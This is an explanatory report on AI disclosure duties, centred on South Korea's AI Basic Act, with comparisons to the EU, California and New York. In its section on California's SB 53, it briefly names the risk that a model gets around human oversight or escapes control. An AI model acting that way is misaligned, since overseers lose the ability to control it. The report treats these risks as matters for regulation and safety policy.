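# What providers of high-impact AI must publish: risk policies, training-data summaries and named responsible persons

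## What a public disclosure duty is

A public disclosure duty is a legal requirement to put information where anyone can read it. For example, food makers must list ingredients, and companies on a stock exchange must publish their accounts. Since 2025 several governments have extended such duties to artificial intelligence (AI). South Korea has the most complete rule for systems that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with an enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules that the government issues under the Act. A company that offers such a system in Korea must now publish how it manages risks, explains results and protects users, and whom to contact. The European Union, California and New York have their own disclosure laws, which cover different companies and require different information.

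Suppose a company in Seoul trains a loan-scoring system on two million past loans from four banks and sells it to banks. Each loan record gives the borrower's age, income, occupation and debts, and whether the borrower repaid. When someone applies for a loan, the bank enters the same kind of details, the system returns a score, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. The officers nearly always follow the score. One applicant has just been refused and wants to know why.

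The company is invented, but its product would probably count as "high-impact AI", the Korean legal term for AI used in listed fields that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Article 2 of the Act lists these fields, which include nuclear plants, the grading of schoolchildren and, explicitly, loan assessment, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

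### Five separate duties

A law can require an AI provider to publish information for everyone, give it to users, file it with an authority, keep records for inspection, or explain a decision to the person it affects. People call all of these duties "transparency" and so confuse them. Korean law has a version of each.

The company publishes by posting a public notice, a page that the applicant, a rival firm, a newspaper and the government can all read without asking. The notice covers the system as a whole, so it cannot include the reason for any one refusal. A reader might learn from it that the scores are based on income, debts and occupation, but not that this applicant's second car loan was the deciding factor.

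Article 31(1) of the Act imposes a smaller duty to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. This duty falls on the provider (the Korean term is "AI business operator"). But under guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, the user is the business or person that receives the product. For the loan-scoring system, that is the bank. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, gives a similar example in which the firm that buys hiring software is the user, while the job applicant is only an "affected person", to whom nobody owes this notice. Park, who belongs to the presidential council that wants the Act amended, thinks the ministry is protecting the wrong people.

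A user notice can also be very short. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary of the final decree, a provider may put it in a contract, a manual or the terms of service, show it on a screen, or post it on a sign. No notice is required where the use of AI is obvious. Terms of service and posted signs are often open to everyone, so a user notice can look like a public notice, but it contains only the fact that the product uses AI. Park finds it uncertain whether a general announcement of this sort satisfies the Act, which refers to notifying users beforehand.

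A filing goes to an authority, and the public may never see it. Korean law requires little filing from the loan-scoring company. The company must judge for itself whether its system is high-impact, and if unsure, it may send the ministry a description of the service and ask for a ruling. Filing is compulsory for developers of far larger systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) that also meet tests of novelty and risk. Article 32 requires these developers to submit the results of their risk work to the minister but does not require them to publish those results. In early 2026 Park counted no Korean model of that size.

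Records stay inside the company until an inspector asks for them. The loan-scoring company must document the steps it takes to make the system safe and trustworthy, and keep the documents for five years. The file might include error rates for each age group, or minutes of a meeting where someone raised a problem with the data. A journalist cannot open an official investigation. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister may do so after learning of a possible breach or receiving a complaint.

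The refused applicant wants an explanation. Article 3(2) of the Act lets an affected person ask for a clear account of the logic behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. The right looks weak in practice. In the official English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 3 is titled "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and it does not appear in DLA Piper's list of breaches that can lead to a corrective order. The applicant also has rights under the Personal Information Protection Act. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the AI Basic Act and social security, points to Article 37-2, which gives people rights of consent and information when AI processes their data.

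These duties can call for different amounts of detail about the two million loans. The public notice might cover them in a sentence, while the company's records could describe every field in the data and every gap. The user notice would leave them out, and an explanation to the applicant quite possibly would too, because the applicant needs to hear about their car loan rather than other people's repayments.

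### The Korean notice

Article 34(1) of the Act lists five measures that a provider of high-impact AI must take, and a sixth entry allows the presidential council to add more. Publishing is not one of the five. The duty to publish comes from Article 27 of the decree, No. 36053. Older summaries cite Article 26, the rule's number in the September 2025 draft. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026).

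The table lists the measures beside the four items that the provider must post on its website or at its place of business. The left column follows Park's translation of the Act, and the right column follows Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree. The phrases after "including" come from the slightly fuller wording of the draft decree, which the law firm Lee & Ko reported in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025).

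| What the provider must do (Act, Article 34(1)) | What it must post (decree, Article 27) |
|---|---|
| Draw up and run a risk-management plan | The main points of the plan, including policies and organisation |
| Draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in overview, the training data, as far as technically feasible | The main points of the plan, including criteria and methods of explanation |
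| Draw up and run a plan for protecting users | The protection measures |
| Put people in charge of managing and supervising the system | The name and contact details of whoever does so |
| Prepare and keep documents that prove these measures | Nothing; the documents stay on file for five years |

Providers disclose only part of what their duties involve. The ministry's guideline on providers' duties breaks the five measures into more than twenty items, including risk identification, testing, monitoring after release, regular inspections and staff training. The public sees only the main points of two plans, a set of protection measures and the name of a responsible person. The provider may also leave out trade secrets.

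The duty is least clear for training data. The Act mentions an overview of it only as one part of the explanation plan, and the decree requires that plan's main points. A company could argue that the two million loans are a main point because every score derives from them, but it could as easily leave them out by arguing that the main points are its criteria and its method of explanation. The draft's reference to "standards and explanation methods" would, if anything, have supported the second argument.

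The public disclosure covers even less of human oversight. A company may have a team with the power to switch the system off, and the ministry's guideline covers ways for people to intervene, but the website gives only one person's name and contact details.

A complete notice for the loan-scoring system might therefore fit on one screen. It could state that a risk committee meets every quarter, that scores depend mainly on income, debts and occupation, that a bank may ask for a second scoring, and that the head of model risk answers questions at a given telephone number. Under the decree, the company could display this notice at its place of business instead of on its website. That option makes sense for a clinic or a shop, but it does little for a loan applicant who has never heard of the company that produced the score.

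The government amended the decree in July 2026 through Decree No. 36506. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists provisions on public procurement, the definition of groups at a disadvantage in using AI, and support for start-ups, none of which concerns the notice.

### The guidance period

The ministry is enforcing little of this for now. When it released the draft decree in September 2025, it promised a "guidance period" for fines but did not say how long it would last. By January 2026, it had said the period would last at least a year and would also cover investigations and corrective orders. This affects the public notice because the first sanction for failing to post one is a corrective order. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes the exceptions to the guidance period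 as cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, so failing to post a notice is unlikely to qualify.

The duty has applied since 22 January 2026. A provider without a notice is already in breach, though the ministry is unlikely to contact it about this.

The period is to last "at least a year", so it can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry's announcement set no closing date. The ministry could presumably extend the period without a change in the Act, because it decides when to investigate, but neither Shin & Kim nor the International Trade Administration reports a decision to do so. In April 2025, a member of the National Assembly proposed delaying enforcement of the Act itself by three years, but the bill did not get through committee. According to Park, the presidential council also considered a delay but settled for amending the Act after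 it had taken effect.

### Laws elsewhere

EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that people can use for many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The nearest EU category to high-impact AI is the high-risk AI system. California law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

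| Law | Who is covered | What they publish | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers of high-impact AI | The four-item notice | In force since 22 January 2026; guidance period until January 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models | A summary of the training data | In force since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
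| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | An entry in an EU database, most of it public, with contact details, purpose and a short description of inputs and logic | Originally due on 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 a delay of up to 16 months |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A report on each new frontier model; large developers also publish a frontier AI framework, their policy for managing catastrophic risks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
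| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A description of the training data | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework similar to California's | Signed in December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 |

Of the foreign rules, only the European one on high-risk systems would apply to the loan-scoring company, because credit scoring is also on that list. The company has no general-purpose model, it used a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, and its product outputs a score, whereas AB 2013 covers systems that generate content such as text and images.

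Korea's disclosure rule is unusual. California requires a detailed risk policy from only a few of the world's richest AI developers, and both California and the EU require training-data summaries from makers of generative or general-purpose AI. Korea draws on both kinds of disclosure, adds a named responsible person, and applies the rule to any firm whose system falls in a listed field, including one with a single product and a handful of banks as customers.

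### What publication is supposed to achieve

Supporters of these duties expect publication to help people choose. A bank choosing between two loan-scoring systems could read both notices and prefer the supplier that tests for errors among older borrowers. An applicant could, in principle, find out which system a bank uses and apply somewhere else. On this view, the notice is meant for customers and, like a label, needs to be short and easy to compare.

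They also expect it to expose companies to outside scrutiny, even if customers never read the page, because intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, lawyers, insurers and campaign groups have the time to study a notice and can pass on what they find. The American law firm Baker Botts, in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, credits the Korean rules with bringing accountability through written programmes that others can audit. A researcher might notice that the loan-scoring company promises quarterly reviews and ask for the date of the last one. A lawyer for the refused applicant might quote the promise in court. Knowing this, the company might take more care over its policy before publishing it.

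## Which systems are covered, and who decides

A company must notify the public only if its system counts as high-impact AI. In Korea, the company itself decides whether the system qualifies. If it concludes that the system does not, it need not tell anyone.

### The two-step test

Article 2(4) of the AI Basic Act sets out a list of fields and a condition about harm. In CSET's translation, the fields are energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, judgements that strongly affect a person's rights (such as hiring and loan assessment), transport, government decisions about public services, and the grading of schoolchildren. The government can add fields by decree. The draft decree added none, according to Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*.

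An AI system's field depends on its task, not the company's industry. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's column for the news site iNews24, 이근우 (2026) gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI. Its screening system belongs to the hiring field.

In the second step, the company judges whether the system could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Eichen, in a 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, suggests that the ministry's guideline introduced this step and that the statute alone would cover every system in a listed field. But in CSET's translation, the definition in Article 2(4) includes the potential for significant impact, so the second step seems to come from the statute itself.

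Under the draft guideline, a company weighs the nature of the rights at stake and how far the AI raises the risk to them, according to the law firm BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). For decisions about individuals, Eichen adds, it also matters whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether the person can recover from the harm. For medical devices, the classes in a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, determine whether the AI counts as high-impact.

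이근우 compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in CVs and only helps the person who reads them. The other scores and ranks applicants. Only the second is likely to be high-impact, because in practice it determines who is rejected.

The loan-scoring system from Seoul is in a listed field. It probably meets the second condition too, because a refusal can leave someone without a home or a business, and the loan officers nearly always follow the score.

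### The provider judges first

Under Article 33 of the Act, as paraphrased in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, providers must review in advance whether their AI is high-impact and may, if necessary, ask the minister to confirm. The article's official English heading, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's version, is "Confirmation of high-impact AI". Some summaries of the Act instead describe the decision as the government's. For example, *통합적 접근의 명암*, a 2025 report by Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar for the American think tank ITIF, refers to the "designation" of high-impact AI.

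The ministry's guideline on providers' duties describes the request as optional. A company that considers its own system high-impact can start carrying out its duties without one, though the ministry may disagree with that assessment in a later investigation.

According to 이근우, the ministry accepts online requests for a ruling only from companies that have already done their own review and reached a conclusion, and the request must include an overview of the training data. The ministry also runs a free support desk, which gives advice but no rulings.

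The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply, or 60 in complex cases. A dissatisfied company then had ten days to request a second assessment, which could take another 30 days. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, describes these deadlines in its comments on the draft. Even a favourable answer gives limited protection because, according to Eichen, it is administrative guidance that does not bind a court.

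이근우 advises companies to record their reasons when they decide that a system is not high-impact. The record should identify the AI, the field they compared it with and the reason they found no serious effect. Without this record, a company cannot prove that it carried out the review.

### Where the definition is unclear

Suppose a bank stops buying scores and builds the same loan-scoring system itself. It now assesses loans with its own AI, but it provides customers with loans, not AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this case at a seminar in November 2026.

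The difficulty comes from the word "provide". The Act divides providers into developers, who develop and provide AI, and AI-using businesses, which offer a product or service using AI that a developer has provided. A bank that builds its own system arguably fits neither definition. It would then not have to give public notice or tell applicants that AI assesses them. Kang wants the law to rule out this reading, but did not say that such a bank is exempt.

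The reading fits the wording better than the purpose of the list. Loan assessment is listed because of its consequences for applicants, which are the same whoever built the system. 이근우 seems to assume that the law covers the car-parts maker, even though it provides AI to nobody. But 이광욱 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, another column by a lawyer from the same firm, notes that a company does not become an AI-using business merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI. That case is easy because no outsider depends on the summary. A bank that builds its own loan-assessment system falls between these two cases, and an applicant it refuses might find no notice, even though there might have been one if the bank had bought the score.

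An officer's power to override the score can also affect whether a system is covered. Eichen explains that under the guideline, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if that person approves the output without really reviewing it. 이근우 warns that a screen with only an approval button may itself be evidence that the review was a formality.

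Banks will find it easy to point to a human decision-maker. Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) reports that a revised guideline for the financial sector leaves final decisions and responsibility with staff. The FSC (2026), Korea's financial regulator, planned to apply the guideline from 22 June 2026. The presence of an officer is therefore a poor guide to how much the score influences a decision. Judging that influence would require knowing, for example, how often officers depart from the score. The loan-scoring company has to classify its system before selling it, when it may not know how each bank's officers will behave.

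Insurance pricing is harder to classify. The Act refers to judgements "such as" hiring and loan assessment, so 이근우 thinks this entry could also cover decisions to accept or reject insurance applicants. Kang finds it unclear whether it covers premium calculation, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring. A premium usually threatens neither life nor safety, and an insurer can refund an overcharge, which counts against high-impact status. But a high enough premium has the same effect as a refusal. Kang wants a rule that lets companies predict whether a system is high-impact, without asking for all such systems to be classified that way. According to Kang, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but don't meet the legal definition.

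Companies also alter AI that someone else developed. Eichen reports that the rules for the largest models use a threshold of one third of a model's parameters, the numerical values it learns in training, to help decide whether a company that modifies the model takes over the developer's safety duties. High-impact AI has no numerical threshold. Under the ministry's guideline, the test is whether the altered system is still essentially the same, considering its performance, risks, purpose, field of use and reliability. A company could therefore become a developer without changing any parameters. For example, a company that builds an applicant-ranking service on a general-purpose chatbot model has created a high-impact system and owes a developer's duties for it.

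### Developers and AI-using businesses

Shin & Kim give Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on AI models, as an example of an AI-using business. A company that only puts AI output into its own content is a user and has none of these duties. A company can be both a developer and an AI-using business. The loan-scoring company is probably both, since it develops the system and supplies the finished product to its users, the banks.

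Where two companies share the work, each answers for the stage it controls. The table condenses Eichen's account of the guideline.

| Duty | Developer | AI-using business |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covers risks from design, data, training and testing | Covers risks in actual use and updates them from complaints and incidents |
| Explanation | Documents the training data and how the system works | Writes the plan for explaining results and publishes its main points |
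| User protection | Builds safeguards such as error detection and an emergency stop | Handles complaints, objections and compensation |
| Human oversight | Sets criteria for intervention and builds the tools | Applies the criteria and keeps the power to pause the system |
| Records | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |

The division matters most for training data, because the company that publishes the explanation plan may never have seen the data. Article 27 of the decree lets that company ask the developer for material, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. 이근우 therefore recommends that the contract give the company a right to the developer's documents.

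The decree also treats an AI-using business as having dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection if the developer has done so and the business makes no major change to the system. Eichen thinks the business must still adapt the developer's measures to its own setting. Human oversight and record-keeping always remain the business's own responsibility, so it cannot use the developer's responsible person as its own.

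A company that has fully complied with the Credit Information Act or the Digital Medical Products Act counts as having met its duties under the AI Basic Act, according to Daeryun, a Korean law firm. For lenders and makers of medical devices, this could matter as much as the definition itself. Some of them may be able to lawfully omit the four-item notice.

### Questions to the support desk

Companies find the rules hard to apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned the transparency rules, including labels on AI-generated content. The second-largest group, 117 enquiries or about a quarter of the total, concerned high-impact status. The count excludes companies that did not think to ask or chose not to. It also covers requests for advice rather than formal rulings, so it does not show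 how many systems the ministry has confirmed as high-impact.

Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University whom 조 interviewed, blames the phrase "significant impact", whose meaning depends on the reader's point of view. Seon wants a clearer definition in the Act or a binding decree. The ministry has so far relied mainly on guidelines, which are quick to change but not binding. It issued its guideline on high-impact status on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

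Another revision is under way. In September, 서울신문 (2026) reported in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* that the government aimed to publish it in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. January is also the earliest the guidance period can end. If the revision is late and the ministry does not extend the period, companies could face investigations under criteria that the ministry is about to replace.

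### The European exemption and its register

The EU AI Act also lets a provider decide that a system in a listed field is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the system must pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. A loan-scoring system does this, so it stays high-risk in the EU even if an officer carefully reviews the score. In Korea, such a review could take the system outside the definition.

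European law also treats a bank that builds its own AI system as a provider, because its definition includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons. Under Article 49(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, it must also register the system in the EU database and state the ground for the exemption, with a short summary of its reasoning. A journalist could then look up the system, read why the company considers it exempt and challenge the argument.

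These rules do not apply yet. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, has moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, as 이광욱 reports. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would also have ended registration for systems whose providers claim the exemption. 이광욱 does not say whether the adopted amendment does this. Either way, the public will probably find little in the register before December 2027.

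Korea has no comparable register. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list for the Act includes an article on confirmation but none on registration. Suppose a journalist checks the websites of twenty Korean lenders and finds a notice on three. Some of the other seventeen may buy their scores from a company that posts the notice itself. Others may have built their own systems and concluded that they provide no AI, or may have officers who make the decisions themselves. The rest may be breaking the law. The journalist couldn't tell which explanation applied to which lender. The ministry could find out by asking for their files, but it is generally holding back investigations during the guidance period.

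### Thresholds based on size

A numerical threshold leaves less room for this kind of doubt. California's stricter duties depend on computation and revenue. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but computation is harder to check because the developer holds the figures. Korea's computation threshold applies to high-performance AI, a separate category from high-impact AI. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can belong to both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

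Korea uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative. According to Cooley, an American law firm, a company without a Korean office must appoint one if its total yearly revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (about $680 million), its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or it averages more than a million daily users in Korea. A foreign company below all three thresholds can still be a provider of high-impact AI.

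CCIA opposes the computation threshold. It argues that developers achieve more and more with less computation, and that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would not be covered even though its abilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold. It would prefer a test of what a system can do. Such a test might measure danger better, but it would again require judgement.

### The dispute over scope

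Industry groups want a narrow definition mainly because they fear that companies will face duties for uses they never planned. The same general-purpose model can be used in a hospital or a recipe app. CCIA asked the ministry to count only systems that a company intends for a listed field. It also asked the ministry to treat a business that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-impact use as the developer, which the ministry's guideline now largely does. CCIA also wanted a 15-day procedure for clearly harmless systems, or protection from liability for companies that make a reasonable judgement while they wait for a ruling. Kim and Omaar object more broadly that designations and reporting duties create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

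The request for legal protection is reasonable because some of these cases are hard. A test of intended use would be easier to abuse, since the company itself describes what the product is for. A vendor could call a ranking system a "decision aid" while customers rely on its rankings.

Civil-society groups already consider the definition too narrow, and Lee describes their objection to how surveillance is treated. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel drew criticism for robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. The high-impact rules would probably not cover the robots, because the draft guidelines generally excluded surveillance that poses no direct danger to life or body. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 2(4), which covers basic rights as well as physical safety. To be covered, however, the robots would also have to fit one of the listed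 fields. Oh Byung-il, director of the campaign group Digital Justice Network, contrasts the Korean law with the EU's, which bans some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The campaigners also object that hospitals, employers and banks need not explain anything when they use AI on patients, job applicants and borrowers, because the ministry classes these organisations as users. CCIA wants to move duties from developers to the organisations that put AI to use, and argues that "user" should mean the person who finally receives the product or service. It wants to relieve developers, whereas the campaigners want someone to be accountable to the people affected, but either argument could put a duty on organisations such as banks.

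## Published risk-management policies and organisation

A company that accepts that its system is high-impact must then write the notice. The first item is its risk-management policy, which describes how the company identifies, assesses and reduces the harms the system may cause, and who at the company does this work.

### Policies, assessments and reports

Companies write several kinds of document about risk that are easily confused. A loan-scoring company's risk policy might state that staff test the system every quarter and that a committee discusses the results. A risk assessment records what staff found in one system, for example that it gives low scores to 14% of borrowers over 60 who go on to repay. A model report gives test results for a new version when it is released. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a software fault that lowered every self-employed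 applicant's score for a week.

Readers can learn from a published risk-management policy whether the company is likely to notice its system's errors and what it has promised to do about them. The policy describes a procedure, so it does not show how safe the system is. Two companies could publish identical policies even if one company's system made three times as many errors as the other's.

### Korea: the main points

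The Korean notice has to give the main points of the policy but need not include any assessment, test results or incidents. The company decides how much detail to include.

The ministry expects far more of the plan itself. Its draft rules of September 2025, as Baker Botts describes them, call for a company to manage risk from a system's design to its retirement, with technical, legal and ethical reviewers taking part. The company would use a set method to find and rank hazards, change its controls when the system or its use changes, and learn from incidents.

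The ministry released its guideline on these duties on 22 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines*. A version written before the Act took effect has thirteen pages on the risk-management plan, a seventeen-page form for the company's safety file, a self-assessment checklist and a worked example from hiring.

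### California: a framework and a report

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists ten matters that the framework must cover. The developer has to describe how it

1. draws on national and international standards and on the industry's best practices;
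2. sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them;
3. applies safeguards on the basis of those tests;
4. reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs new disclosures;
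7. protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. governs itself internally so that staff carry out all of this;
10. manages the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The committee notes that the bill prescribes no particular standard for these topics and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the fifth item by writing that it consults outside experts when it sees fit.

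The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a thousand unfair loan refusals, for example. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

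SB 53 requires a second document, the transparency report, whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a model.

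Readers can therefore compare the two documents. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the report should include the result. No similar report accompanies the Korean notice. Californian developers send some information only to the authorities, including reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from in-house use.

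SB 53 is weaker than some of its supporters wanted. The committee records that lawmakers dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest American state bills failed and that those that passed mirror what the industry already does. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) graded SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law gives the public a "disclosure of intent" rather than the verified compliance the principles call for.

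### The EU and New York

The European rules on risk policies apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm across society. Providers of these models can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and a report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

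Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of the two documents, but only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California requires the policy to be published and keeps a few reports confidential, whereas the EU documents are mainly for the regulator.

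New York has largely copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

New York adds a registration requirement. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three contacts who answer questions from the government. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the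 facts change, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day without one. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article of 14 November that cites industry sources, reports that registration began in the autumn.

The statement contains nothing about risk, and the public will not see the contacts. But the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a journalist in New York will be able to see which developers accept that the law covers them, something journalists cannot find out about Korean lenders.

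### Two versions of one entry

Suppose the loan-scoring company has to fill in the risk-management part of its notice. It could write this:

> We manage risks responsibly and in line with international standards. A dedicated team reviews our AI regularly and takes appropriate measures where necessary.

Or it could write this:

> Every quarter we test the system on loans that ended in the previous two years. Among borrowers who repaid in full, no more than 10% of any age group may score below 600, and the rates for any two age groups may differ by no more than 3 percentage points. If the system exceeds either limit, the head of model risk must suspend it within five working days. The sales department cannot overrule the suspension. The risk committee reviews the limits every March. We post the test results within a month of the end of each quarter.

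Nothing that happens at the company could prove the first version false. A firm could post it whether it had one part-time reviewer or forty full-time ones. Because this version mentions a policy and a team, the company could argue that it meets the decree, and the decree's wording does not obviously rule that out.

The second version can be checked because it states in advance what counts as keeping the promise. It defines an error, identifies the loans to test, sets a limit on the error rate and a date, and gives one person the power and duty to act if the rate exceeds the limit. If the error rate for borrowers over 60 is 14% in the spring test and banks are still receiving scores in the summer, the company has broken the promise.

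Who can check depends on where the evidence is. Anyone can see whether the quarterly results have appeared on the website, but only an inspector or an employee can see whether the sales department pressured the head of model risk. If the company deleted the last sentence of its policy, the error limits would still be testable, but not by outsiders.

A checkable policy can still be a bad one, since a limit of 40% would be as easy to verify as one of 10%. The test also includes only people who received a loan, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If banks have always turned away a certain kind of reliable borrower, the system could keep doing so and still pass the test every quarter.

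Fixed numbers can cause problems for the company too. A recession might push the system's error rate to 11%, and the company would then have to switch it off or break its promise, even if the loan officers would make more mistakes without it. The company therefore has an honest reason to want some room for judgement, but a company with no intention of acting would want the same wording.

### How published frameworks score

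Large AI developers have published risk policies since 2023, at first voluntarily, so researchers have had time to grade them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. These frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They have little to do with loans, but they show how companies write about risk when they choose their own words.

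*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) provides the most detailed grading. It scores all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion is scored from 0%, if the company does not mention it, to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

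These marks are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated the score a company would get by taking the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. That score was 54%, three times the median, so companies could evidently use much firmer wording. This result needs some caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best passage came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company without a very powerful model gives up little by promising to restrain one.

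The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026) both include a grade for frameworks. The 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the 2026 edition, published in July, covered nine. In the 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. The table shows the five companies that appear in all three gradings.

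| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D+ | D |

The gradings agree on the top two but place Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues read only the text of the framework, and they marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's panel graded more loosely, giving a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Stelling and colleagues' percentages are therefore the better guide to what companies have put in writing.

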